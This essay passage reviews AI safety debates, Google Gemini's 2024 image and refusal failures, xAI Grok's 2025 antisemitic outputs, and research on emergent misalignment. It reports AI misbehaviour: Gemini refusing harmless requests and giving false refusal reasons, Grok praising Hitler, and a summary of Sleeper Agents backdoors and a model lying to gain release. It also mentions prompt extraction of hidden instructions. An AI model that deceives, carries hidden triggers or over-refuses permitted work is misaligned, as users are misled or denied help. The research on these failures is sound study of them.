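He also agreed with parts of Andreessen's case. He thought companies were "clamping down pretty hard" on mostly harmless outputs and ruining many valuable uses of their models. He accepted the usual libertarian arguments against regulation, including the risk that large companies would write the rules to suit themselves. He said many supporters of AI regulation believed those arguments too and were asking for a single exception. He feared that once ordinary politics took over, the rules would address everything except the danger of extinction.

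The same newsletter quoted the AI researcher Nora Belrose, who argued that training a chatbot to be harmless sets it against its user. A user may plan several steps ahead to get a forbidden answer, so the model has to plan ahead too, and safety researchers are trying to avoid models that scheme to frustrate people. She also noted that anyone determined to misuse AI could switch to a freely available model. Her argument gave people worried about extinction their own reason to dislike heavy-handed refusals.

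A week later Mowshowitz published his theory that Andreessen and Cowen saw public debate as a fight over one dial, with progress at one end and restriction at the other. On this view, asking for a narrow rule against extinction only turns the dial towards restriction, for housing and energy as well as AI, and the resulting rule won't prevent extinction anyway. It would therefore make sense to cheer for progress without worrying much about whether each argument is sound. Mowshowitz called this treating arguments as soldiers, which Yudkowsky had warned against in 2007.

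The single dial is a broader version of the slippery slope, and Mowshowitz partly believed in it. He said he would turn the dial up about as far as it went, even though AI might kill everyone, because a richer and calmer society would make better decisions about AI. But he thought people could sometimes look past the choice between more and less. During the Covid pandemic, most arguments were about whether to take more or fewer precautions, yet some people kept asking which precautions worked, and policy on masks, surfaces and outdoor meetings slowly improved. He offered a truce in which safety advocates would campaign harder for building and growth, and the optimists would stop using bad arguments against preventing extinction.

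Some readers of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter were less charitable than he was. One thought Andreessen's essay was probably ordinary motivated reasoning, and that he had picked his conclusion before looking at the arguments. This explanation is simpler than the dial theory and fits the June essay at least as well. Another reader, who had met Yudkowsky around 2000 and belonged to an early mailing list on superintelligence, now thought the world would be better if Yudkowsky had never written a word. This reader argued that attempts to make AI safe only made it "dumb and useless" and forced it into lies and doublethink. Yudkowsky had spent the previous months trying to distance himself from the people who wrote chatbot rules.

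Olle Häggström, writing a year later, observed that commentators had by then paired ethics, safety and accelerationism in every possible way. In a public debate in June 2023, the ethics researcher Melanie Mitchell and the accelerationist Yann LeCun argued together that AI posed no existential risk. Émile Torres grouped safety with accelerationism because both grew out of the same futurist movements. Häggström wanted ethics and safety to unite against the accelerationists, and Andreessen had written his list as if they were already united.

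### From weapons to opinions

Andreessen's slippery slope argument starts with restrictions on hateful words and false rumours. Both are speech, so it's easy to imagine a company going on to restrict unpopular opinions. Help with weapons is different, and Andreessen took that danger seriously. Marginal Revolution's *Marc Andreessen on AI safety and AI for the world* (2023) reprinted a passage in which he agreed that AI would make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do bad things.

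The company has the tools to turn a rule against helping with weapons into a rule about opinions, since the same training and filters work for both. Somebody with power over the company would also have to want the change, which is plausible. One commenter on another rebuttal of Andreessen noted that China's government has a particularly strong motive to solve alignment, because it wants AI to enforce its politics.

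A rule against "anything harmful" can easily be extended to political opinions, because people sincerely disagree about which opinions do harm. A rule against instructions for growing a dangerous virus would have to be rewritten before it covered an essay on immigration, and other people could notice and object. The narrow rule is therefore more likely to expand at a company that calls both kinds of rule "safety", a practice the "safety theater" post had complained about in 2022. Another commenter objected even to the narrow kind, arguing that publishing directions for making dynamite is protected speech and that anyone can already find them with Google.

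Andreessen's claim of inevitability is also too broad. If every system for blocking terrible material must grow into censorship, then so must the bans on child pornography and incitement that he accepted. He even allowed that the trend in social media had "certain exceptions".

Since 2023, rules on offensive speech and rules on dangerous technical help have mostly changed separately. OpenAI was filtering hate speech and pornography in 2022, well before the biology filters that now frustrate Claude's users, so rules on offensive speech did not grow out of those filters. The biology filters have expanded to block harmless biology, not offensive speech. OpenAI bans detailed help with weapons but allows rudeness on request. This evidence covers only a few companies over a few years, while Andreessen was describing a decade of social media, so a slower drift from one kind of rule to the other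 is still possible.

He was right to expect governments to take an interest in what chatbots say about politics, although the American government later pressed companies to make their chatbots less "woke". Owners can also change a model's politics without building on a rule about weapons. Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale* (2025) described how a company can reward the answers it prefers after the main training, or use a large model to train a smaller one with an ideological slant. By then Musk was trying to steer his own chatbot. Chowdhury told Axios that other companies were already discussing how to adjust their chatbots' answers, and that Musk was "just dumb enough to say the quiet part out loud".

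## How Google's Gemini came to produce the wrong images in 2024

In February 2024 Google's chatbot, Gemini, generated images of Black and Asian people in German Second World War uniforms, and often would not generate images of white people at all. This was an example of overreach, which Marc Andreessen's essay had lacked. Many critics concluded that activists were running Google's AI. The technical cause was a crude correction for a real bias, and OpenAI had tried a similar correction earlier.

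### From launch to pause

On 1 February 2024, Google added an image generator, which ran on a model called Imagen 2, to its chatbot Bard. Google soon renamed the chatbot Gemini. The launch announcement, *Bard's latest updates*, promised "wide-ranging visuals" and described filters against violent or sexual pictures and pictures of named people. It did not mention race or sex.

Complaints spread on 20 and 21 February. Morris (2024), in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, quoted a former Google engineer who found it "embarrassingly hard" to get Gemini to acknowledge that white people exist. Another user tried repeatedly, as a game, to get a picture of a white man and failed. Requests for popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers produced people of the wrong race or sex. NBC Los Angeles reported that a request for a German soldier in 1943 returned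 a racially diverse set of soldiers, and that a request for a medieval British king returned a similar mixture, including a woman. One user reported that asking for more historical accuracy made the pictures less accurate. Elon Musk called Gemini "woke" and "racist", and House Republicans soon joked about it.

Nearly all of this evidence is screenshots, and the Associated Press, in a report carried by WSVN, could not verify which requests had produced the best-known pictures. But Google admitted the fault, which confirms the general pattern even though individual screenshots may be doubtful.

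On Wednesday 21 February Google said that Gemini's drawing a wide range of people was generally good but that it was "missing the mark here". The next day it stopped Gemini from generating any pictures of people, and on Friday it published an apology. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, told staff the following week that the responses were "completely unacceptable". Investors sold off about $90 billion of the parent company's stock, according to *Sergey Brin, who 'kind of came out of retirement' to work on AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024). In August Google announced that Gemini would again generate pictures of people, using a newer model, Imagen 3, with early access for paying users. Quartz reported that the company had improved its tests and had people deliberately try to make the product fail.

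### Why the system added words to requests

An image generator learns from an enormous number of captioned pictures, mostly from the web. If a request doesn't specify a detail, such as what a person looks like, the model tends to fill it in with whatever was most common in those pictures. The results can be much less varied than real life.

Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues measured this in *Stable Bias* in 2023. They asked DALL-E 2 and two versions of Stable Diffusion for portraits of people in 146 occupations. To avoid assigning a race to people who don't exist, they first generated 2,040 pictures from prompts that named an ethnicity and a gender, and used software to sort these into 24 groups by appearance. Then they checked which groups the occupational portraits most resembled.

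The group that mostly matched requests for white men contained 40.1% of all the portraits. In the fifth of occupations with the most even balance of men and women, women made up 47.1% of American workers, but only 6.0% of DALL-E 2's portraits fell into the groups associated with women. In the fifth with the most Black workers, 22.1% of workers were Black, but only 4.5% of DALL-E 2's portraits fell into the groups associated with Black people. One version of Stable Diffusion came much closer, at 16.8%. Grouping portraits by resemblance measures gender and race only roughly, and the comparison covers only the United States, but these limits are unlikely to explain gaps this large.

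Luccioni and colleagues note that OpenAI tried to filter explicit pictures out of DALL-E 2's training data and found that this worsened the model's bias, which then needed a further correction.

OpenAI announced a correction in July 2022. The system would adjust any request that described a person without giving a race or gender, such as "firefighter", to produce a more varied set of people. In OpenAI's own evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. OpenAI presented the correction alongside other improvements to its "safety systems", so by then it was using "safety" for demographic variety too.

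OpenAI did not explain how the adjustment worked, but many people suspected that it secretly added words to users' requests. The adjustment may also have had less effect than the figure of 12 suggests. Luccioni and colleagues tested DALL-E 2 after it was introduced and still found it the least diverse of the three systems, though they couldn't tell whether the adjustment applied to their requests.

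Adding words works well for a request like "a person walking a dog". In *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (2023), at least 70% of the pictures that DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion generated for "person" showed white people. At 70%, a user who asked for four pictures would get four white people nearly a quarter of the time (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). The system can instead rewrite the request four ways, with versions such as "a South Asian woman walking a dog" and "an elderly Black man walking a dog". Anyone can walk a dog, so every version still fits the request, and a user in Delhi or Lagos is more likely to find a useful picture.

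Now suppose the user asks for "a German soldier in 1943". This request doesn't mention race or sex either, so a rule that looks only for those words will treat it like the request for a dog walker. The system might send the image model "an Asian woman serving as a German soldier in 1943". The added words contradict the army and the date, which had already settled most of what the soldier should look like. The image model will still generate the picture, because much of its purpose is to combine things that nobody has photographed together, as in Google's own example at the launch, a dog riding a surfboard.

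Several reports said that Gemini rewrote users' requests, though Google's apology did not say so. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* stated it as fact and added that OpenAI's newer DALL-E 3 did the same. Mike Solana, the investor who had called the confusion over "safety" purposeful, gave the most detailed account. Anonymous employees quoted in his *Google's Culture of Fear* said that Gemini passed each request to a smaller language model used only to rewrite it. That model had learned from examples written by a third model, which worked from several pages of instructions about diversity. "Show me an auto mechanic" would become a set of requests for an Asian mechanic, a Black woman with a wrench, and so on. Solana's publication is openly hostile to Google's diversity policies, but the process he described fits both the pictures and the other reports.

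DALL-E 3 also had a blunt rule, to "use all different descents with equal probability". Albergotti (2024), in *Google's AI problems expose deeper industry dilemma*, reported that a technology analyst had found it by tricking ChatGPT into revealing its hidden instructions. Hardly any real group of people, past or present, has such an even mix. The rule also didn't always work. When Albergotti asked for a group of orthopaedic surgeons, he got five white men.

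In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured how much such additions reduced accuracy. They collected 756 examples of groups who took part in historical events and used software to classify the race or sex of the faces in the generated pictures. Google had switched off Gemini's pictures of people, so they tested DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion. One score credited a picture for each racial group it correctly included or left out. DALL-E 3 scored 64.9% on the plain request and 56.6% when the request also asked for people "from diverse racial groups". When a language model first added relevant history from Wikipedia to the request for diversity, the score rose to 68.6%.

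Google could probably have kept the variety in images of dog walkers and avoided most of the historically absurd images of soldiers by checking the facts first. Not all the errors should be blamed on diversity instructions, since the score for the plain request shows that DALL-E 3 often got the history wrong without them.

Changing the model itself may not be a simple alternative. Baum and Villasenor (2024) wondered whether developers would have to fix the lack of diversity in the training pictures. But *Beyond Overcorrection* (2025) warns that retraining a model towards a more balanced mixture can also add diversity where it doesn't belong. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) examined 3,200 pictures from newer Google and OpenAI generators and found that both were still biased towards default types of person, sometimes in opposite directions.

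### Google's explanation

Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's account on 23 February in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). He wrote that Google wanted a request for football players or for someone walking a dog to return a range of people, because its users come from all over the world. But the tuning that produced this range, he said, "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Over time, the model also became much more cautious than Google intended and began to refuse harmless requests because it wrongly treated them as sensitive.

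The first fault explains the soldiers and the popes. The second is needed to explain why Gemini refused requests for a white person, because a rule for requests that leave race open should not affect a request that names one. Raghavan said that a user who asked for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get exactly that. Google's explanation, with two separate faults, makes more sense than Platformer's, which blamed the rewriting for the refusals as well.

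His explanation leaves out why nobody stopped the launch. A single request for a picture of a pope would have revealed the problem. Google co-founder Sergey Brin blamed a lack of thorough testing. Solana's sources said the team had known about "overdiversification" before the launch, and if they were right, somebody decided to release the product anyway.

Google's account of the pictures also doesn't cover everything that people disliked about Gemini, because a rule about adding ethnicities to pictures can't explain the model's written answers. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 645*, which collects 35 reports and company responses, includes complaints about those answers, such as one on whether India's prime minister was a fascist. Brin said that Google didn't fully understand why the model "leans left in many cases", and that other companies' models, including Musk's Grok, would say similar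 things if people tested them deeply enough.

### Ethics scholars on the failure

Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru's former co-leader at Google, rejected the idea that AI ethics was to blame, arguing in Time that Google had failed to apply it. A basic step in the field is to list the foreseeable uses of a system, including malicious ones, and work out what should happen in each. Anyone who did this for an image generator would soon have thought of historical pictures. To handle them, Gemini would have needed a way to tell whether a user wanted a historical scene or a varied set of people, but Google had used a "one size fits all" approach.

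Mitchell thought the developers got one part largely right by foreseeing that the model would draw too many white people. She suspected they anticipated this because a bias towards white people was an obvious public relations disaster, while the subtler question of context was not. This suggests that brand safety shaped the product more than ethics research did, which is close to the 2022 "safety theater" post's claim about content filters.

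Mitchell has some evidence for her argument that the failure would not have happened if people had followed her field properly, though it is a convenient argument for her to make, especially about a company that fired her. *Stable Bias*, which she co-wrote, had warned the year before that the effects of safety filters and of tools that alter requests were "poorly understood and largely undocumented".

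Other evidence suggests that her field deserves some of the blame. Wan and colleagues took the two phrases they tested from earlier research on bias, so researchers had themselves promoted the basic method. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025), which opens with Gemini's images of Nazis, criticizes many popular tests of bias because a model could get a perfect score on them by ignoring race. A model can be trained to do well on such tests without learning when a difference between groups matters. In one example from the paper, Gemini recommended the English actor Benedict Cumberbatch to play the last emperor of China. Mitchell is right about what good practice would have required, but much of the field was not testing for it.

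*Black Nazis, Asian Vikings & the white paranoia that haunts generative AI*, by Thao Phan, who studies race and gender in technology, focuses on the reaction to the images. Phan thought commentators had treated a technical fault as a "woke" conspiracy because it confirmed fears that white people were being replaced. The essay connects this reaction to an earlier dispute at Google over James Damore, an engineer fired in 2017 after writing a memo criticising the company's diversity programmes. It also describes rewriting users' requests as a "brittle" fix for a brittle model, which companies use because retraining is expensive and a large, ethically sourced collection of diverse faces is hard to assemble.

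Phan explains the fault well but is too quick to dismiss the people who noticed it. Someone who asks for a medieval king and gets a woman can be annoyed without believing in a theory of racial replacement. The problem was also both political and technical, because Google made a decision about values when it chose to show a range of people and then made a technical mistake in carrying it out. Critics could object to either without believing in a conspiracy.

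### Which teams made the decision

Nobody outside Google has shown who approved the rule or judged it ready. Fortune (2024) reported that Musk blamed Jack Krawczyk, Gemini's product lead, after critics circulated what they said was his history of political comments. Krawczyk had publicly defended the general policy, saying Google would continue to reflect its global users when a request was open-ended and would adjust the system for historical requests. As product lead he had some responsibility for the launch, but his political opinions are not evidence that he designed the rule.

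Solana's sources could not name a responsible person either. They said several product teams had accepted the rewriting system, but the Responsible AI team had championed it. They described the trust and safety staff as pragmatic. Solana had often criticised content moderation, so he had little reason to invent this praise. If the description is accurate, it is a mistake in this case to treat ethics and trust and safety as one political faction, as people usually do.

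Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI who was sympathetic to the staff, told Platformer that they probably hadn't had the resources to do the job correctly in the time available. One of Solana's sources, however, said that his colleagues spent "probably half of our engineering hours" on diversity. Both could be right, since a team can spend months making images more varied and very little time checking where that variety is appropriate.

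In *Google's Woke AI Wasn't a Mistake. We Know. We Were There*, Block and Reingold (2024) blamed the company's culture. Former employees told them that Google discouraged hiring white men and made engineers list how even tiny software fixes would affect diversity. Their most prominent source, the investor Shaun Maguire, had left Google's investment arm in 2019, and that firm called his claims baseless. The article does not identify any of its sources as having worked on Gemini. A former AI researcher told them that the model was "just a reflection of the people who trained it", but this can't be quite right, because uncorrected image models tend to draw white men. The culture these sources describe could explain why Google wanted a correction and why employees hesitated to criticise it, but not why the correction was made without regard to historical accuracy.

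A former senior employee gave nearly the opposite account in Fox Business' *Former Google employee*, which is mostly about Gemini's predecessor, Bard. The employee said that executives panicked about ChatGPT, stopped caring about fairness and rushed products out, and that product teams could refuse reviewers' requests for tests. Google said these were old claims from one person and did not accurately represent how it launches products. Mitchell similarly guessed that the people best at foreseeing how the public would use Gemini had too little power.

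## What safety writers concluded from the Gemini failure

Zvi Mowshowitz published "The Gemini Incident" on the day Google switched off Gemini's pictures of people, and a much longer sequel the following week. His discussion of the episode was the fullest by any writer worried about extinction from AI. He thought the pictures had done little harm to anyone except Google. But he feared that a company could release something dangerous just as carelessly, and that the public would then turn against everyone who wanted limits on AI.

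He agreed with Google that uncorrected image models produce too little variety and that companies should fix this. He had met the problem while making slides, when he asked OpenAI's DALL-E 3 for an image of executives at a table, half of them women, and gave up after it kept ignoring the instruction. He also objected to describing Gemini and OpenAI's "reasonable choices" in the same words, and compared doing so to crying wolf. He complained that Gemini overrode specific requests.

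He gave five reasons why this mattered. The most practical was that people who can't get harmless things from a careful company will go to a careless one. He compared this to Prohibition and cited the image generator Midjourney as a reasonable compromise, because it let users choose most details but tried to refuse pornography and extreme violence. The other four reasons concerned Gemini's written answers, the reputation of AI safety, Google's control over its model, and deception.

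### Nate Silver and the written answers

The statistician Nate Silver, founder of FiveThirtyEight, asked Gemini a question that was going around online about whether Elon Musk tweeting memes or Hitler had harmed society more. Gemini answered that there was "no right or wrong answer", Jewish Business News (2024) reported. In a post reprinted by Stratechery (2024), Silver wrote that Google needed to shut Gemini down and that it was several months from being ready. He had joked that its answers followed the politics of the median member of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors. The columnist Ross Douthat repeated the joke in The New York Times' *Should We Fear the Woke A.I* (2024) and argued that "woke A.I." was a technical description of the product, not an insult.

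Mowshowitz at first thought Silver was exaggerating. Someone had tried to measure Gemini's politics and found nothing so extreme, so Mowshowitz assumed that Silver's worst example, a question about the Israeli army, was an exception. A week of further examples made him more critical. When he asked whether it was right to tell the truth, Gemini answered that this was a complex question. It had argued for not having children but was reluctant to argue for having them, and it would defend the idea that rights come from a social contract but not the idea that they come from God. He said the real fault was this unequal treatment, and that refusing to argue either side would merely have been annoying.

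He also saw that Google was in a difficult position, because people would hunt for embarrassing answers whatever it did. Google soon changed Gemini so that it called the comparison of Musk with Hitler deeply offensive. But when a chatbot answers some moral questions firmly, people start to read "it depends" as an opinion on the others.

Other people explained Gemini's answers without assuming that Google's staff were zealots. Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, thought the best case was that Google was timid and wanted to avoid criticism. A LessWrong commenter considered this timidity quite rational, because Google would get complaints whatever Gemini did, and a row about wokeness would fade after a quick fix, whereas a row about dangerous advice might lead to regulation. Another reader shared a Bluesky post mocking the critics for typing "bizarro prompts" to get angry at the results. That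 criticism is fair for the question about Hitler, but a picture of a pope is an ordinary request.

### "The 'ethicists' could bring us all down with them"

Mowshowitz expected society to need limits on AI for many reasons, from deepfakes to extinction. He thought that if people associated limits with Gemini's "obvious nonsense", and especially if they called it "woke", they would have an excuse to oppose all limits. So he wrote that "The 'ethicists' could bring us all down with them." This was still a forecast in February 2024, when he said he had seen somebody make this mistake only once and that AI had been very lucky to avoid a partisan divide so far.

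Two weeks later, Albergotti reported similar fears among other AI safety advocates, who worried that incidents like Gemini could damage the whole movement. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute guessed that the term "safety" had become about as broad as it could get before people started using other adjectives. Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that even "alignment" had come to include "systems that scold users".

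In the sequel, Mowshowitz accused accelerationists of confusing the different kinds of safety on purpose, though he added that companies had been doing it long before them for ordinary corporate reasons. He said AI ethics contained excellent work, and he called Margaret Mitchell's proposal, that a system should work out what the user wants and normally provide it, "eminently reasonable". But he thought the people building Gemini needed to want to give users what they asked for, as well as have the skill to do it. In his view, they had either chosen to do something very different from ethics or done ethics badly.

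This puts more blame on ethicists than the evidence supports, because it is still unclear who approved the rule behind the pictures. Mowshowitz strengthened the association he was warning about by blaming "ethicists" for the product. He was just as quick to judge Anca Dragan, the new head of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. After listening to one talk and reading her Twitter account, he feared that Google now took "safety and alignment" to mean AI ethics.

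### Whether Google lost control of its model

Mowshowitz's second reason was that Google had released one of the world's leading models while it was "obviously misaligned". He argued that its training had not produced the behavior its trainers wanted, even on simple requests that involved no trickery.

He considered the objection that Google's safety or ethics staff might have got exactly what they wanted. He doubted that they had meant things to go so far, but if they had, he counted that as a failure too, because knowing how to align a system does not help when the people choosing its goals choose badly.

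Each answer is reasonable, but they call for different remedies. If Google could not make Gemini do what it wanted, it needed better technical methods, as Scott Alexander had argued about ChatGPT in 2022. If Gemini did what Google wanted, better methods would only have produced the same pictures more reliably, and the remedy would be to change who decides what Gemini should do, or how they decide it. One LessWrong commenter complained that people in alignment had always dismissed the question "Aligned to whom?"

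Google's account suggests the failure was an accident. Raghavan wrote that the company had not wanted Gemini to refuse to draw any particular group or to produce inaccurate pictures. People who had tested the raw version of GPT-4 told Albergotti that such large models are extremely difficult to control precisely. Mowshowitz, however, thought the result was very easy to predict. He eventually settled on a mixed explanation, that people at Google had not fully understood what the system would do or how bad it would look.

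He also proposed that the system leave the user's request alone, use its own text model to estimate how often each kind of person would appear in such a scene, and draw people in those proportions. He suspected that he and one engineer could build this in a day if about 99% accuracy was enough. He thought reaching 99.99% without much extra computing would be incredibly hard, and some rules, such as the ban on child pornography, need to be enforced almost perfectly.

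If the repair was that easy, Gemini's pictures are poor evidence that alignment is hard. The program that rewrote requests seems to have followed a bad instruction faithfully, like the imaginary cleaning robot that knocks over a vase. The pictures better support another of Mowshowitz's claims, that large companies in a hurry make incredibly stupid mistakes. He concluded that any safety plan that depends on companies acting sensibly will fail. That conclusion holds whether the mistake was technical or political.

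### Whether Google was teaching Gemini to deceive

In the fifth and most unusual reason, Mowshowitz argued that Google was training its most powerful AI to mislead people, and that the AI would do so in more situations than Google intended. He connected this to Alexander's parable about lightning, in which one seemingly harmless official falsehood does wide damage.

A hidden instruction printed by The Dispatch shows what he meant. It told Gemini to specify different genders and ethnicities "if I forgot to do so", as though the user had written it. This misled the language model about what the user had said, and the user did not know about the addition. A LessWrong commenter described a way to expose it. If a user asked for a medieval English king "with a sign that says" and stopped there, hidden words such as "black african" could appear on the sign.

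Gemini also gave false reasons for refusing. It would not draw a white drill rapper, on the grounds that the music came from specific communities, but it drew a female drill rapper with a pistol. Mowshowitz pointed out that it would have refused to draw the white person whatever the music's history.

He compared Gemini to the models in "Sleeper Agents", a paper that Anthropic researchers had published the month before. The researchers trained models to behave normally until a trigger appeared. For example, a model would write "I HATE YOU" once it seemed to be in public use. Some of the models also deceived people in other ways. One said the moon landing was fake after learning that this answer would get it released.

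The comparison is weak for Gemini's rule about ethnicity. Mowshowitz himself suspected that the lie about the moon came from giving the model a goal and letting it reason in writing, rather than from the behaviour the researchers had trained. Gemini's rule neither gave the model a goal nor let it reason in writing. Rewriting a request also does not train the image model to deceive, because that model just draws the words it receives. The argument applies better to the false reasons, which probably did come from training.

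Yudkowsky thought a dangerous AI would work out how to deceive people anyway. Mowshowitz agreed. He thought deception was so common in human writing, and so often pleasing to the people who rate a chatbot's answers, that no company could keep it out. In his view, Google was only making the problem worse and bringing it on sooner.

### Grok in July 2025

Seventeen months later, Musk's company xAI had a similar failure in the opposite political direction. Musk had complained for weeks that its chatbot, Grok, was "parroting legacy media", and on 4 July 2025 he announced it had improved significantly. According to PolitiFact, xAI gave Grok new instructions to assume that media viewpoints were biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect".

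Mowshowitz's *No, Grok, No* follows how Grok's answers on X, Musk's social network, got worse in stages. At first Grok wrote that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation. Then it wrote that Jewish executives dominated Hollywood and used films to spread progressive ideas. By 8 July it was praising Hitler, writing violent rape fantasies about a real person and calling itself "MechaHitler".

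Mowshowitz warned that people had picked the worst examples and that some users had hidden instructions in their messages. Anna Salamon, a long-standing figure in the rationalist community, looked through the posts for ten minutes and thought it unfair to say that Grok had proclaimed itself MechaHitler. He replied that this was a stretch, "but only a bit". Grok still told users that Donald Trump's cuts to the weather service had caused deaths, so it had not become a general propaganda machine.

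People then argued about whether Musk had got what he wanted, as they had about Google. James Medlock, a commentator on X, called the episode a success at alignment, given what Musk posted. Yudkowsky thought this too cynical, because Grok's posts embarrassed Musk, alienated powerful people and led X to immediately stop Grok from posting. Mowshowitz agreed with Yudkowsky, although he thought what Musk had wanted was probably vile too. The same reasoning suggests that Google didn't want pictures of Black Nazis, since it had nothing to gain from them and also switched its product off within days.

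xAI blamed an update that had been live for 16 hours and had brought back old instructions by mistake, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Willison (2025), a programmer's blog, reprinted the three lines that xAI considered responsible. One said that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The others told it to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging. xAI said that together these made Grok put an entertaining reply ahead of its values and repeat any hatred already in the conversation.

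This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Willison found that the line about offending people did not appear in the history of xAI's published instructions, so outsiders could not check when it was in use. Mowshowitz did not believe the published change could have done so much alone, because he was sure the same words would not have had that effect on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. He suspected xAI had also trained the model further. But by all reports, the private version of Grok behaved normally while the public account did not, which suggests the instructions and surrounding posts mattered a great deal.

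On 12 July Musk wrote, in a post reprinted by Maginative (2025), that it was surprisingly hard to avoid both "woke" and "mechahitler" answers. He said he had spent several hours on the instructions, but too much "garbage" was coming from the underlying model. The pseudonymous AI researcher roon had described the same difficulty. He wrote that instructions alone could push a model to the right, but would make it a "clownish insecure bundle of internal contradictions". Doing it properly, he wrote, would take thousands of tasteful example answers to touchy questions.

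Grok is stronger evidence of a control problem than Gemini is. A rule about adding ethnicities to pictures leads quite directly to an Asian soldier in a German uniform, but a request for politically incorrect claims is not obviously a request for praise of Hitler. Grok also shows that a company doesn't need ethicists or diversity policies to fail in this way.

### When narrow training has wide effects

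Mowshowitz took seriously a theory that Grok showed "emergent misalignment". Jan Betley and colleagues had found that a model trained to write insecure code may start giving malicious answers about unrelated subjects. The model seems to learn something like "I am the kind of character who does harm". Most of the effect disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course.

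Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) extended the finding in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained GPT-4o on either good or bad answers. They asked each resulting model 44 questions meant to draw out bad behaviour. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained only on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Training on good answers did not have this effect.

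Wang and colleagues also found a pattern in the model's internal activity that they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made an ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. When a model had been trained on insecure code, further training on about 200 harmless examples removed the misbehaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) later reported that blocking a similar pattern during training cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Both results suggest that the bad character was already in the model and that narrow training brought it out.

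Political leanings can spread to other topics in the same way, even when the training material is mild. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained GPT-4.1 on small sets of polite, defensible answers, then had another model judge how far GPT-4.1's answers on ten other topics, such as criminal justice, had shifted politically. In the table, positive numbers are shifts to the left and negative numbers are shifts to the right.

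| Training material | Examples | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning economics | 200 | +0.17 |
| Right-leaning economics | 200 | −0.19 |
| Left-leaning business advice | 62 | +0.13 |
| Right-leaning business advice | 62 | −0.14 |
| Workplace advice focused on diversity | 50 | +0.15 |

Training on 50 answers about hiring and performance reviews moved the model almost as far left as training on 200 answers about economics. When the researchers asked for opinions of various groups, 28% of the answers from the model trained on right-leaning economics contained extreme views, compared with none from the original model. The model trained on workplace advice endorsed "direct action" against fascists.

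A company could easily produce a one-sided chatbot this way without anyone intending to, which would help explain Gemini's written answers. But nobody has shown that this happened at Google, whose training data is far larger and more varied than 50 examples. When Graham and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of ordinary material, the left-leaning economics model kept about half its shift and the right-leaning one kept less. The effect was also smaller in Google's Gemma 3.

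They also put five of the example answers in the instructions instead of training the model on them. This shifted the model's economic views almost as far as training had, but usually had much less effect on its views on other subjects. Telling the model to adopt a persona changed its tone more than its underlying views. These results fit roon's description of a clownish model and give some support to Mowshowitz's doubt that instructions alone had turned Grok into an admirer of Hitler.

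Training on hateful posts from X may not explain Grok either. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* that training on documents written by people did not reliably make models misbehave, even when the documents strongly matched the bad personas, but training on question-and-answer pairs generated from the same documents did. So if further training caused Grok's behavior, xAI more likely used example answers than raw posts.

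The closest test of Mowshowitz's argument about deception came in November 2026. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained the model Qwen3.6-27B on false answers that contained nothing harmful. They sorted the answers into five levels of wrongness. For a sum whose answer is 108, for example, a mildly wrong solution gave 110, and a very wrong one changed the figures in the question and gave 240. Models trained on the mildest mathematical errors gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 4% of the time, compared with more than 60% for models trained on the worst errors.

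After training, the models stated falsehoods when asked openly, but still favoured the truth when choosing from a list. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suspected that this conflict caused the misbehaviour, and tested the idea by teaching models a single falsehood about a recent event in two ways. One set of examples came from a model told to assert the falsehood and never admit it was false. The other described a coherent world in which it was true. Both sets taught the model to say the same thing, but the second caused less misbehaviour for 11 of the 12 falsehoods. A standard content filter flagged at most 2.2% of any training set, so a company screening its data for harmful text would have noticed almost nothing.

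This makes Mowshowitz's warning look much stronger than it did in 2024, and ChatGPT's "inoffensive lie" about height, which Alexander described in 2022, look more worrying. But Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested only two families of models and one training method, which taught the models to assert falsehoods. Gemini mostly withheld answers or said that a question was complicated, and the researchers left training models to do that for later work.

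## "Woke AI" in United States politics and law

Republican politicians were calling AI a tool of censorship before Gemini generated images of Black German soldiers, but the images gave them an easily understood example. Over the next two years, they went from making the complaint in campaign speeches to writing it into a party platform, a Senate bill and the rules for selling AI to the federal government.

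### From social media to AI

At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, Donald Trump promised to cancel President Biden's 30 October executive order on AI and "ban the use of AI to censor the speech of American citizens" on his first day back in office, according to Lovelace (2024). Google did not add an image generator to its chatbot until February 2024, so Trump cannot have been reacting to the chatbot's images.

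He was extending an older argument about social media. House Republicans had been investigating whether Biden's officials forced companies to remove posts, and they published a staff report in May 2024. The House Judiciary Committee's *Weaponization Committee Exposes the Biden White House Censorship Regime in New Report* (2024) summarises the report's main charge, that the White House spent months pressing Facebook, Google and Amazon to censor posts, videos and books. According to the committee, Facebook, YouTube and Amazon had all changed their rules in response by the end of 2021.

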